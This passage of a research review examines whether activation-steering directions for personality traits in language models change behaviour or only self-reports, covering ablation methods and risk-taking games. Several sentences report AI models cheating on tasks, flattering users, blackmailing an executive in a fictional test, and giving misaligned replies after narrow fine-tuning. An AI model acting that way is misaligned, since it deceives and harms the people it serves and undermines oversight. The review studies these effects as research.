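Changing the prompt also shows that the starting rate of agreement reveals little about how much steering will change it. The main experiment told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. Under a neutral prompt, the model agreed with every true statement before steering, but steering at half the main dose cut this to 70%. The same half dose lowered agreement by only 3% under the casual prompt. Comparing the logit gaps between "yes" and "no" before and after steering would show whether steering moved the logits by a different amount under each prompt or whether the answers were already closer to flipping under the neutral one.

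The test was arguably unfair to steering. Buchan built the vector by subtracting agreement from disagreement, so it was bound to contain a general push toward "no", as Buchan acknowledges. Its failure to isolate sycophancy may therefore reflect a poor choice of contrast rather than the absence of a sycophancy direction. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) suggests a better contrast by distinguishing genuine agreement, where the user's claim is correct, from sycophantic agreement, where the model repeats a claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise have given. The model says "yes" in both cases, so subtracting one from the other should cancel most of the general push toward "yes".

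Buchan's own measurements support the objection. The activations behind sycophantic and factual agreement had an overlap of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same activations. The model evidently represents the two kinds of agreement differently, but the steering vector had roughly equal components in both sets of activations, so it did not reflect that difference.

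The objection is right about sycophancy, but it also applies to many trait directions. Extracting an "extraversion" direction from answers in which agreeing always meant being extraverted involves the same choice of contrast. An easy check would be to add true statements unrelated to personality, such as "Paris is in France", to the questionnaire. An extraversion direction should barely change the logit gap on these statements.

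### Does the direction promote the answer token?

A direction could also raise the score of a particular token, such as "5", without affecting the tendency to agree. Researchers can check for this without running an experiment on the answers. They take the dot product of d with the vector used to compute each token's final score, then rank the tokens to see which ones d promotes directly. If "5" and "agree" are near the top for an "extraversion" direction, that effect alone could explain a rise in ratings.

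*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used this kind of projection to predict where steering would work. The models completed short prompts that each had one correct next token, such as the continent a country belongs to. At each layer, Billa applied the model's output step early and counted how often this already gave the correct token. Over 24 sets of prompts with two possible answers each, the highest count at any layer predicted how much steering could change the answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 on five models.

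Billa's explanation is that the output step is roughly linear, so adding d to the activations changes the token scores by about as much as the output step would give for d alone. This projected score for the target token correlated at 0.73 to 0.84 with the actual change in the token's probability. A classifier could read the answer from the activations at every layer with over 93% accuracy, but steering at early layers had no effect. In these tasks, a direction changes the answer when the output step converts it into a higher score for the answer token.

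Steering in personality studies seems to work at least partly through something other than a direct effect on the answer's score. A vector added to the residual stream stays there to the end, so its direct effect on the score of "5" doesn't depend on the layers in between. If this effect were the main one, steering late in the network should work about as well as steering early. In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, steering Llama worked best at roughly layers 5 to 18 of 32 and markedly less well at later layers. Buchan got the largest effects at layer 8 and almost none at layer 24.

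This is evidence against direct promotion of the answer token, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers extracted a new vector at each layer, and the vectors from late layers may have been worse. It isn't evidence against response bias, because middle layers could represent agreement in general and later layers could turn this into "yes" or "5" depending on the question.

The vocabulary check is most informative at strong doses. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that as the dose grows, the token scores depend less on the prompt and approach the scores obtained by projecting the rescaled direction alone. The model then outputs mostly the few tokens at the top of the list. The researchers saw this with directions for "evil", "depression" and "joy". At a moderate dose, the prompt and the later layers still affect the output, so the list predicts it less well.

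*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a direction that passes the check. The direction makes a model backtrack, stopping partway through its reasoning to reconsider an earlier step. It might have worked just by making words like "wait" more likely, but the researchers added up the direction's projection onto such words and concluded that its effect on them could not explain the backtracking.

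A direction can pass this test and still promote particular words indirectly. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of steering refusals, reports that some vectors give no meaningful tokens when projected directly. Projecting what individual attention heads would write to the residual stream in response to these vectors did give meaningful tokens. A head can thus turn a direction that looks unrelated to any word into one that promotes particular words.

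### When promoting words is part of the trait

A defender of the trait interpretation can reply that a direction may promote certain words because it changes the trait. Outgoing people talk about parties and friends more than reserved people do, so a direction that produced extraversion should make "party" more likely. The directions that Frising and Balcells found separated adjectives for the two ends of each trait, as one would expect if trait words and trait-consistent answers share a representation.

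The reply is convincing for "party" but not for "5". The digit is linked to extraversion only because the questionnaire uses high digits for agreement, and reversing the scale would make the same digit mean introversion. Where trait words appear also matters. An extravert mentions parties when the conversation allows it, while a direction that only promotes the word will also insert it into an explanation of tax law.

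Numerical ratings are harder to defend in this way. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight models to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. Steering along a state's direction moved its rating the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. Averaged over models, the rating changed by 0.9 to 2.1 points between the negative and the positive dose. On the two smallest Llama models, they compared the effects with those of 20 random directions, and the real direction had a larger effect than all 20 in four of the eight cases.

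Other results in the study suggest that the ratings are not very specific. Without steering, the rating was more closely associated with the model's position along the matching direction than along any of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. The ratings also changed little when the question was about the user instead of the model. Higher numbers always meant more of the state named in the question, so a direction that promoted high digits would also have raised the ratings. Researchers could test for this by steering toward happiness and asking the model to rate how sad it is, or how long its last reply was. Happiness should lower the sadness rating and not change the length rating, while a preference for high digits should raise both.

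### Rotating labels, order and scales

Reversing the rating scale can separate a preference for certain numbers from a preference for agreement, but only if some items keep the usual scale. If a researcher reverses it on every item, a preference for high numbers still pushes all the answers the same way, now toward disagreement. Meyer and colleagues reversed the rating scale on every item. Across 29 scales and tasks, models had answered less consistently the more reverse-keyed items there were, with a correlation of −0.95, and this pattern remained after the reversal. They suggest reversing the rating scale on half of the items, which nobody has tested.

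Combining this with reverse-keyed items would separate the effects of steering on the trait (t), on agreement (a) and on the preference for high numbers (n). The table gives the change in how strongly the model agrees, first in symbols and then for t = 0.8, a = 0.3 and n = 0.2.

| | Usual scale (5 = agree strongly) | Reversed scale (1 = agree strongly) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed items | t + a + n = 1.3 | t + a − n = 0.9 |
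| Reverse-keyed items | −t + a + n = −0.3 | −t + a − n = −0.7 |

Half the difference between the row averages gives t, here (1.1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.8. Half the difference between the column averages gives n, and the average of all four cells gives a. This calculation has the same weakness near the ends of the scale as the earlier one, so logit gaps are safer here too.

Forced-choice questions avoid the tendency to agree, but the model may prefer a particular label or position. If the extraverted answer is always option "A" and always comes first, a direction that makes the model choose "A" more often looks like an extraversion direction. Averaging over four versions of each question, which combine both answer orders with both ways of assigning the labels, cancels a fixed preference for a label or a position.

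The answer labels have to be rotated in the extraction prompts as well as in the test. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) examined vectors built from multiple-choice questions and found that a vector often steered better toward the intended answer when that answer had a particular label. The favoured label varied between sets of questions, and was "B" for one set about accepting correction from humans and "A" for one about the model's awareness of what it is. If the trait-consistent answer is "A" throughout extraction, subtracting the averages leaves the difference between "A" and "B" in the vector. Labelling that answer "A" in half the prompts and "B" in the other half cancels most of this difference.

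Researchers should also report the results for each label separately. Suppose one direction raises the logit gap by 2.0 when the extraverted answer is labelled "A" and lowers the gap by 0.4 when that answer is labelled "B", while another direction raises the gap by 0.8 under either label. Both have an average effect of 0.8, but only the second works regardless of how the answers are labelled.

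## Do the steered model's actions change with its answers?

A direction can pass every test of labels and rating scales and still change only what the model writes about itself. Someone who claims to be adventurous but never takes a chance doesn't have an adventurous disposition. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) treats traits as tendencies that recur across tasks, so a disposition to take risks should affect a model's bets as well as its questionnaire answers. Actions also help to distinguish a disposition from a description of a kind of person, since both predict the same questionnaire answers. Frising and Balcells saw little effect in free text, but their questions gave the model little chance to show extraversion.

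### When a prompt supplies the trait

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared self-reports with behaviour in 12 chat models, using tasks that measure risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score sharply but had no detectable effect on sycophancy, measured by how often the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after the user disagreed.

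In the largest Qwen model tested, with 235 billion parameters, the links matched the human direction 82% of the time, compared with 43–50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Results from small models may therefore not carry over to large ones.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested whether the mismatch arises because human personality terms don't fit language models. It used 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing too readily or hedging. Self-reports still didn't track behaviour, except for verbosity.

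The questionnaire and the task may also put the model in different states. A persona instruction may have less influence when a page of game rules follows it. If both are given in one session, however, the model may act in line with its answer simply because it has just written it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models' stated intentions for a specific task agreed with their behaviour only within a single session.

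Steering allows a fairer comparison. The researcher adds the same direction at the same layers in both settings, and runs them separately so that neither answer can influence the other. If ratings change and choices don't, the reason can't be that the model overlooked an instruction. However, Kocielnik and colleagues recompute their unit of dose, σ, for each task, so the same dose is equally large relative to normal variation in each setting, but the added vectors differ in length.

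### Two games and two questionnaires

Kocielnik and colleagues steered four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. Each played two games that psychologists use to measure risk-taking. In the Columbia Card Task, 32 cards lie face down, and the model is told how many are loss cards. Each good card earns points, while a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump earns money, but the money is lost if the balloon bursts, which happens at an unknown point. In both games, the model gives in advance the number of cards it would turn over or pumps it would make.

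The score for each game is the log-odds that the model names more than half the maximum. For self-report, the researchers used DOSPERT, which has questions about risky activities, and the Big Five Inventory, which has no questions that mention risk. They calculated a risk-taking score from the Big Five answers by adding extraversion and openness and subtracting the other three traits, because people who take more risks tend to score higher on the first two and lower on the rest.

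They steered with each direction at +1 and −1 standard deviations and called the difference in score the swing. Suppose the model puts a 25% probability on turning over more than 16 cards when steered at +1 and 16% when steered at −1. The log-odds are −1.10 and −1.66, so the swing is 0.56. If the swings from random directions have a standard deviation (the control SD) of 0.08, this swing is 7 control SDs and would exceed the threshold of 3.5 control SDs from the random average.

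The nine extraction methods fall into four families according to the material behind them.

| What the direction came from | Example | Median swing in the games | Median swing in self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taker (three methods) | "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles (two methods) | "outgoing, energetic, sociable" | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| The model's own choices (two methods) | Boards where it would turn over many cards, minus boards where it would turn over few | 42.1 | 1.8 |
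| Instructions for the game (two methods) | "Take maximum risks" | 6.2 | 6.9 (Big Five), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |

The five methods based on trait descriptions produced swings that passed the control threshold in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but in none of the 40 combinations of method, model and game. The median swings in the games were no larger than a random direction typically produces, so the strictness of the threshold doesn't explain why none passed. Directions derived from the models' own choices passed the threshold in all 16 combinations, which shows that steering could change the models' answers in the games.

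The effect on self-reports also has exceptions. Two of the trait-description directions that worked well elsewhere did not shift DOSPERT scores toward risk in Qwen and OLMo.

### Is the own-choice direction a disposition?

The directions from the model's own choices strongly affect what the model does, which makes them look like better candidates for a risk-taking disposition, but they have little effect outside the game they came from. One built from balloon decisions moved the balloon score by 1.63 and the card score by 0.03. For a model that starts at even odds, the balloon swing takes the probability of a risky answer from about 31% to 69%, and the card swing takes it from 49.6% to 50.4%. Across both methods and all four models, these directions kept 7% of their effect when the researchers switched games.

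How the direction was built suggests a reason. The boards in the card game differ in the number of loss cards, the gains and the penalties, and a sensible player turns over more cards on a favourable board. Subtracting the boards where the model would turn over few cards from those where it would turn over many could therefore give a direction for "this is a good board". Adding that direction would then make the model play as if the odds were better, without making it more willing to accept bad odds.

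Kocielnik and colleagues did not test this explanation. They could have asked the steered model how many loss cards the board contains, or how likely the next card is to be one. Adding a direction that represents good boards might lower these estimates, while adding one that represents a disposition to take risks should not change them.

### Would a stronger push reach behaviour?

Changing behaviour might take a higher dose of a trait direction than changing ratings, so the researchers repeated the experiment at seven doses from 0.5 to 8 standard deviations. They needed random directions at each dose for comparison because random directions moved questionnaire scores five to nine times as far at a dose of 8 as at a dose of 1.

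The trait-description directions produced average swings of 0.0 to 1.3 control SDs in the games at every dose, and 4.6 to 10.6 on the questionnaires. The own-choice directions' effect on the games rose from 37 to 108 at a dose of 3, then fell to 82, with many answers close to the maximum or minimum number of cards or pumps. Their effect on the questionnaires stayed at about 2 to 3.

Some individual effects were larger than the control's at higher doses. Below a dose of 3, the only such effects from trait descriptions were the opposite of what was expected, with Qwen becoming more cautious in the card game. At doses of 3 and above, several directions increased risk-taking by more than the control, nearly always in the balloon game. The direction whose source text mentions gambling did so most often, as we would expect if it carried some content about the task.

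Even a dose of 8 may be too weak to settle the matter. At that dose, the thrill-seeking direction had only about a fifth of the effect on questionnaires that its source text had as a system prompt. The researchers therefore gave the models the source texts themselves as prompts and calculated what share of the total effect fell on behaviour:

behavioural share = b / (|b| + |s|)

Here b is the swing in the games and s is the swing in self-report, both in log-odds. The share is 0.5 when the two swings are equal. Prompts that described a risk-taker or a Big Five profile had a median share of 0.15, so behaviour moved less than a fifth as far as self-report. Prompts that gave instructions for the game had a median share of 0.51.

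This is better evidence than the dose sweep that weak steering isn't the main reason for the gap. But the share was positive in all 12 combinations of trait prompt and model, which suggests that describing a risk-taker makes these models play a little more riskily. A model playing a character would probably show this pattern, with a large effect on self-description and a smaller one on decisions.

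### Taking the shortcuts out of a direction

Only the directions derived from instructions for the game changed both the model's play in the games and its questionnaire answers. These directions could represent risk-taking or something more superficial, such as a preference for large numbers. Following the instruction "Flip as many cards as possible" means choosing a large number, and large numbers are scored as risky in the card game.

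To separate the two, Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve shortcut directions. Some came from contrasts in quantity unrelated to risk, such as "Always choose a large number" against "a small number", or "I counted 47 books on the shelf" against "2 books". Others captured the format of a rating scale, or agreement with the questionnaires' own items. The team removed all twelve from the steering vector before adding it to the model. This is the same arithmetic as ablation, applied to the steering vector rather than to the model's own activations. Adding the shortcut direction for "Always turn over many cards" moved the card score by 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the direction from "Take maximum risks".

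After the removal, directions from game instructions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour, and the remaining effect did not exceed the control at any dose. Most of the loss came from removing the quantity contrasts, and none came from removing the rating-format direction. The own-choice directions kept 74% of their effect on behaviour. All three families of directions that changed self-report kept 64–66% of their effect on it.

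In this experiment, removing part of an instruction-based direction shortened it by only 5% but reduced its effect by 59%. To illustrate, suppose v = (0.95, 0.31), where the second coordinate is a preference for large numbers. If each unit of the first coordinate moves the answer by 1 and each unit of the second moves it by 4.4, the total effect is 0.95 + 1.36 = 2.31. Deleting the second coordinate shortens the vector by only 5% but leaves 41% of the effect. Two vectors with high cosine similarity can therefore have different effects.

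The removed part may not have been a shortcut. Players take more risk in the card game by turning over more cards, so removing "turn over many cards" may also remove part of a real risk-taking policy. The 32% could then understate how much of the effect came from risk. A game in which the riskier option is the smaller number would avoid this problem, because a preference for large quantities would make the model more cautious.

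### Nearly perpendicular directions

The directions that moved behaviour were nearly perpendicular to those that moved self-report. This alone is modest evidence of separate mechanisms, since Braun and colleagues found that vectors for the same behaviour could be almost perpendicular and still steer about equally well. Kocielnik and colleagues obtained stronger evidence when they removed from each vector whatever it shared with the families that moved the other kind of output. Instruction-based directions kept 97% of their effect on behaviour and 102% of their effect on self-report, and own-choice directions kept 92% of their effect on behaviour. The directions' effects evidently don't depend on the little that the two sets share. Combining the two kinds of direction can therefore make a model's reports and actions diverge.

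The self-report directions, by contrast, overlap considerably. When the researchers removed all the other families that move self-report, the risk-taker descriptions kept only 7% of their effect and the Big Five profiles 33%. The Big Five profiles contain no risk vocabulary, but some of their words, such as "impulsive" and "unconventional", also appear in the risk-taker descriptions. Some of the overlap could come from this shared wording or from a general representation of a bold, unconventional person, but the experiment doesn't identify what the shared part represents.

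### Why this is not just a preference for high numbers

Trait-description directions may do more than promote certain answer tokens, even though they don't change behaviour. Their failure in the games is evidence against one version of the token explanation, in which they make the model favour large numbers in general. Both games take a number as the answer, and a larger number counts as riskier, so such a direction should have increased the number of cards and pumps, as the quantity directions did.

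This test could miss a narrower preference for the digits "4" and "5" alone. But that preference would largely cancel out in the Big Five score, which reverses 16 items and subtracts three of the five traits. The trait-description directions moved that score about as well as they moved DOSPERT.

Agreement with the questionnaires' own wording is a more serious alternative explanation. A direction built from answering "5" instead of "1" to the DOSPERT items had a cosine similarity of at most 0.036 with the direction built from descriptions of risk-takers. That direction's similarity with another self-report direction was between 0.58 and 0.77. For one Big Five profile, though, the source text's closest match to a Big Five item was about as close as for the direction built from the items themselves, so overlap in wording could explain much of that profile's effect on that questionnaire.

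On balance, these results fit the hypothesis that the directions encode a description of a kind of person. Steering changes the model's self-descriptions coherently across two questionnaires with different wording and scales, but its bets mostly stay the same.

### Are the games a fair test of the trait?

These games are poor evidence of a general disposition in people, too. Kocielnik and colleagues point to a 2017 study by Frey and colleagues, which found that people's self-reported risk-taking agreed across questionnaires, while behavioural tasks agreed only weakly with one another and with self-report. Human risk-taking also differs between domains, so someone who climbs mountains may keep all their money in a savings account. If the games measure a person's disposition badly, a direction that gave a model the same disposition might also fail to change its choices in them.

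This weakens the games as evidence that the model lacks the disposition, but it isn't evidence that the model has it. Anyone claiming that it does would still have to name actions that the trait should affect and show that steering affects them. Financial choices, or choices between a safe and a risky plan, would be reasonable candidates.

The measurements also cover a narrow range of behaviour. Each captures a single decision, taken from the token probabilities before the model has written anything. In the balloon game, so little of the probability fell on valid answers that the score describes only a small part of what the model was likely to write. An agent that works through a task over many steps has more opportunities to show a trait, and a small shift in one step can lead to another in a later step. The study covers only one trait, in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller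 than those companies deploy as agents.

### Directions that do change actions

Several studies have found effects on actions with other traits or other methods. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B from its answers to 50 moral dilemmas, such as whether to help a coworker or donate to charity. They then had the model play the Dictator Game, where one player divides $100 and the other has no say. The model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. Steering also made it cooperate more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A preference for large numbers can't explain that increase, because the game has only two options.

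Such a preference could have contributed to the dollar amounts, because in all three games where Sun and Zhang tracked dollars, being more generous meant choosing a larger number. Their Overfishing game would be a useful check, since a considerate player there takes fewer fish. Steering strongly away from altruism also increased the amounts offered in two games. A simple altruism direction wouldn't do this, and the researchers suggest that selfishness may lie along a different direction. Another possible explanation is that strong steering disrupts the model generally.

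As they increased the strength of their forgiveness vector, a judge model rated the replies as more forgiving, but the steered model's choices in several games became less forgiving. Someone who graded only the text would have concluded that the steering had worked. In a game about trusting a partner who had betrayed it, the steered model talked about "rebuilding confidence" and recommended sending a small sum, around $30, as a cautious first step.

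How the directions were extracted can't fully explain why steering changed behaviour for altruism but not for risk-taking, because one of Kocielnik and colleagues' failed directions also came from averaging over the model's own responses in character. The dilemmas used to extract the altruism vector may have been closer to the test, since giving up money to help someone is nearly the choice in the Dictator Game. The answer format may also matter. Sun and Zhang let the model write a justification along with its decision, so steering could change the reasons, which could then change the choice, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues read the choice directly. Letting their steered models reason before naming a number of cards would show whether the format explains the different results.

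In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) report wider effects for risk itself. They had Gemma-2-9B choose between pairs of gambles 3,000 times, each time replacing the rejected gamble with a new one, and used the gambles it kept to map its preferences. They then fitted a vector to predict these preferences from the model's activations. Adding the vector changed the model's choices, such as between a 5% chance of $100 and a certain $5, and its ratings of how risky 150 real activities are. A vector of the same length, built from words like "danger" and "safety", had little effect on the choices. This matches the difference between own-choice and descriptive directions in Kocielnik and colleagues' study.

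Zhu and colleagues chose the best layer for each outcome separately, layer 39 for gambles and layer 8 for ratings, and fitted a new vector at each layer. Their transfer from gambles to ratings seems much better than 7% but isn't directly comparable, because the two figures measure different things. Their results show that the same method can find a vector for either outcome. To show that one internal state controls both, they would need to use the same vector at the same layer, as Kocielnik and colleagues did.

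The best evidence on longer sequences of actions comes from *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. In 50 tasks, the model could search the web, run code, edit files or ask the user for help. Steering with an autonomy vector cut its questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised its other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10, as we would expect if the vector made the model more autonomous.

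The vector may not be specific to autonomy. The study also built vectors for tool use, persistence, risk calibration and deference, and all five mainly changed how readily the model acted without consulting the user. The risk-calibration vector only suppressed activity, even though a classifier based on it separated high-risk from low-risk prompts about as well as the tool-use classifier did. The study did not give the steered model a questionnaire, so it doesn't show whether self-reports would have changed with the actions.

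Evidence from a much larger model suggests that directions built from descriptions can change behaviour. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who felt a given emotion, and extracted a vector for each of 171 emotions. Steering with these vectors changed the model's stated preferences among activities, and also how often it flattered users, cheated on tasks or blackmailed someone in a fictional test. IT Brief Australia reports that the model blackmailed an executive in 22% of runs without steering, and that a "desperate" vector raised this rate while a "calm" vector lowered it. These runs used an early snapshot of the model, and according to The Decoder, the released version rarely behaves this way.

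The vectors came from stories about characters in all sorts of situations, so their effect can't come from instructions for the test. But desperation is a passing state, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors track the emotion relevant to the current passage, including the user's, without persistently tracking the model's own. A trait direction would have to influence actions across many situations, even when nothing in the text prompts the trait.

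## What does the loss of trait-consistent answers after ablation show?

Steering tests whether a direction can change a model's answers, but it can't show that the model relied on that direction before it was steered. To test for that reliance, researchers ablate (remove) the direction and check whether the trait-consistent answers disappear. Few studies have done this for personality traits, so much of the evidence comes from related work on sentiment, clarifying questions and grammar.

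### Sufficient and necessary for what?

On the usual reading, adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. *From Behavior to Mechanism* uses "sufficient" and "necessary" this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, draws a similar contrast between removing information from a model and copying it in from another run.

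Whether a direction is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour depends on what the rest of the network is doing. A direction is sufficient if adding it at a certain strength, at certain layers and on certain prompts, produces the behaviour. It is necessary if the behaviour stops when the direction is removed and nothing else is changed. A direction can easily meet only one of these conditions.

Suppose two separate signals, x₁ and x₂, both make a model more likely to agree with an extraverted statement, and an extraverted persona prompt switches both from 0 to 1. The logit gap in favour of agreeing is

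g = −1 + 2x₁ + 2x₂

| | x₁ | x₂ | Logit gap | P(agree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| No persona, x₁ added | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Extraverted persona | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Extraverted persona, x₁ removed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |

Adding x₁ is sufficient to change the most likely answer from "disagree" to "agree". But x₁ is not necessary for that answer, because "agree" remains the most likely answer when x₁ is removed from the model with the persona. The token probabilities would still show that x₁ was contributing, since removing it lowers the probability of agreeing from 0.95 to 0.73.

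Even the probabilities may not reveal a true backup. If the network uses whichever signal is larger, so that g = −1 + 4·max(x₁, x₂), removing x₁ changes nothing when x₂ is at least as large, although x₁ alone could produce the same answer.

A direction can also be necessary for trait-consistent answers without being sufficient to produce them. If the model needs some direction to process a rating scale, removing that direction will eliminate its extraverted answers, but adding more of it won't make its answers extraverted.

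### Why researchers remove a direction at every layer

Removing a direction at a single layer may not be enough, because later layers can rebuild it from the rest of the activation or from information that attention heads bring in from earlier tokens. This is why *From Behavior to Mechanism* takes its direction from layer 40 but removes it at every layer.

In Srivastav's experiments on the direction that separates English from Chinese, the effect of removing the direction depended heavily on the layer. A small Qwen model given Chinese prompts wrote 89% of its characters in Chinese. Removing the direction at an early or middle layer left that figure unchanged, while removing it at the last layer cut it to about 18%. Later layers may have rebuilt the signal after the early removals, or they may never have depended on the early version of it.

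Researchers can also edit the model's weights so that no layer can write along the direction. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) did this in *The Pain Axis* and confirmed that the activations' component along the direction was zero at every layer. When they instead removed a slightly different direction at each layer, the component fell by only about 40%. Checking the component after ablation is therefore worthwhile, because a null result means little if most of the signal remains.

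The effect of ablation also depends on which tokens it is applied to. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a single direction with positive sentiment at one end and negative at the other. Removing it eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews, and removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that loss. The model had evidently stored a summary of each clause's sentiment at the comma. Removing the direction only at emotional words would have left that summary in place.

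Ablating a direction at every layer makes a null result more convincing, but it also makes a loss of trait-consistent answers harder to interpret. A vector that separates extraverted from introverted text at layer 40 may represent something quite different at layer 5, and the ablation removes that too.

### Zero on the axis is not the absence of the trait

Extraversion has two poles, and a person with no extraversion is an introvert, so it isn't obvious what removing an extraversion direction should do to a model's answers. Zero ablation sets the model's position along the direction to 0, the origin of the activation space. That point could lie at the introverted end, the extraverted end, in the middle, or far outside the range that ordinary prompts produce.

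*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that removing a direction this way isn't guaranteed to leave a meaningful activation. In one model, the output after removal was nonsense.

Suppose a model scores 4.5 on an extraversion questionnaire with an extraverted persona prompt, 1.5 with an introverted one and 3.4 with no persona. A researcher then ablates the extraversion direction and repeats the questionnaire with both personas.

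| After ablation | Extraverted persona | Introverted persona | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both match the model without a persona | 3.4 | 3.4 | The direction carried the difference between the personas |
| Both match the introvert | 1.5 | 1.5 | Ablation moved the model to one pole |
| Hardly any change | 4.4 | 1.6 | Other parts of the network carry the difference |

In the second case, ablation made the model introverted, which a negative steering dose could also have done. A researcher who tested only the extraverted persona would see a fall from 4.5 to 1.5 and might wrongly conclude that ablation had removed the model's extraversion. The result also doesn't rule out other representations of the trait, since a large enough push toward introversion could outweigh them and leave both personas near the bottom of the scale.

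To see how zero ablation could produce this, suppose the extraverted persona puts the model at 9 along the direction, no persona at 7.2 and the introverted persona at 4, with

score = 0.6 × position − 0.9

This gives scores of 4.5, 3.4 and 1.5. Zero lies four units beyond the introverted persona, so zero ablation would push both personas to the bottom of the scale.

Mean ablation avoids this problem, but the result depends on the text used to compute the mean. If the researcher averages over prompts without a persona, both personas move to 7.2 and should score 3.4. If the researcher averages over the two persona prompts instead, both move to 6.5 and should score 3.0. The no-persona average is the better test because the researcher has already measured the score it predicts.

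Even mean ablation can leave a model at one pole. When Srivastav set the position to an average over both languages, the Qwen model mostly wrote English. Srivastav interprets this as a default that takes over when the signal for Chinese is missing. A model could similarly have a default personality, so the no-persona score is a better benchmark than the midpoint of the scale.

Another explanation for the third row of the table is that the direction never mattered. If steering along it changes the answers, then the direction can affect them, but the effect of the persona prompts doesn't depend on it. Ratings near the ends of the scale can hide a partial loss of trait-consistent answers, just as they can hide an effect of steering, so logit gaps are the safer measure here too.

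The first two rows are especially hard to tell apart using accuracy scores. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that removing a positive–negative direction from Qwen3-8B lowered its accuracy at classifying sentiment by 37.2 percentage points. On a test with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences, a model that guesses and a model that always answers "negative" both score about 50%. Reporting accuracy separately for positive and negative sentences would show whether the model was guessing or always giving the same answer.

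### Behaviours that ablation reduced

*From Behavior to Mechanism* reports a clear loss, though of a habit rather than a personality trait. Llama 3.3 70B received 100 everyday requests with a mildly unkind or inappropriate premise, such as writing a cheerful reply to someone who is grieving. It responded to 42 of them with a clarifying question instead of an answer.

The study computed the direction from 50 of the requests by taking the model's average activation before it asked a question and subtracting its average activation before it answered. It then removed this direction while the model responded to the other 50 requests, and repeated the procedure with the two halves swapped.

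| | Questions without ablation | Direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test half | 21 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Second test half | 23 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

In the first half, 14 requests switched from a question to an answer and 2 switched the other way. In the second half, 18 switched to an answer and none switched the other way. Removing the random direction changed the wording of most replies but hardly affected whether the model asked a question.

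Nobody had pushed the model toward asking questions here, so this is evidence that it was already using something along the direction. Removing the direction still left 9 questions in one half and 5 in the other, so it wasn't strictly necessary. The share of questions eliminated, 57% and 78% respectively, is more informative than whether the direction was necessary.

The direction could represent how ambiguous a request is rather than a disposition to ask questions. Removing it would then make the model treat unclear requests as clear ones. Part of the direction probably does represent ambiguity. A classifier using the activations of a much smaller Llama model, which had produced none of the replies, predicted which requests would lead to a question with a balanced accuracy of 0.72 (chance is 0.5). The same kind of classifier reached 0.87 on the large model. The study concludes that ambiguity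 alone doesn't explain this gap, but allows that the large model may simply read the prompts in more detail.

Zero may also lie on the "answer" side of this direction. Steering the model strongly toward that side stopped the questions altogether, and ablation could have had the same effect more weakly. Comparing zero with the model's usual position on each of the two kinds of request would help to settle this.

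Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a similar partial loss. They studied Qwen2.5 models that give misaligned replies to many kinds of questions after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. In a model trained on openly harmful advice, removing a "misaligned persona" direction reduced the share of misaligned replies from 21% to 10%. A model trained on insecure code gave misaligned replies only 3.4% of the time, so ablation could not have lowered that rate by much.

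### When addition works and removal does not

*The Steerable Self* compares adding and ablating directions for the Big Five traits in small Llama models. Adding a difference-in-means direction could either strengthen or weaken the models' expression of a trait, and it raised the average score from a judge model by about 25% at the best layer. Ablation produced no reliable shift. Sheta, in *Not Neurotic Enough!*, describes what appears to be the same work and reports that ablation gave partial control at best, without consistent effects in both directions.

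The lack of effects in both directions is partly a matter of arithmetic. Reversing the sign of d changes the sign of h·d as well, so

(h·(−d))(−d) = (h·d)d

and ablation subtracts the same thing either way. If the low-extraversion direction is just the high-extraversion direction reversed, removing one is identical to removing the other. Addition has a positive and a negative version, but ablation doesn't. It can raise some scores and lower others only if the model starts from different positions, which is why the hypothetical test uses two personas.

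Ablation can also leave a model's answers unchanged because of where the model started. Suppose a researcher tests a model without a persona and uses mean ablation, with the mean taken from the same kind of prompt. The model's position along the direction is already near that mean, so ablation should barely change its answers, even if the direction fully controls extraversion. The null result for the Big Five is therefore weak evidence against the claim that these directions realize the traits if the models were expressing the traits only weakly before ablation.

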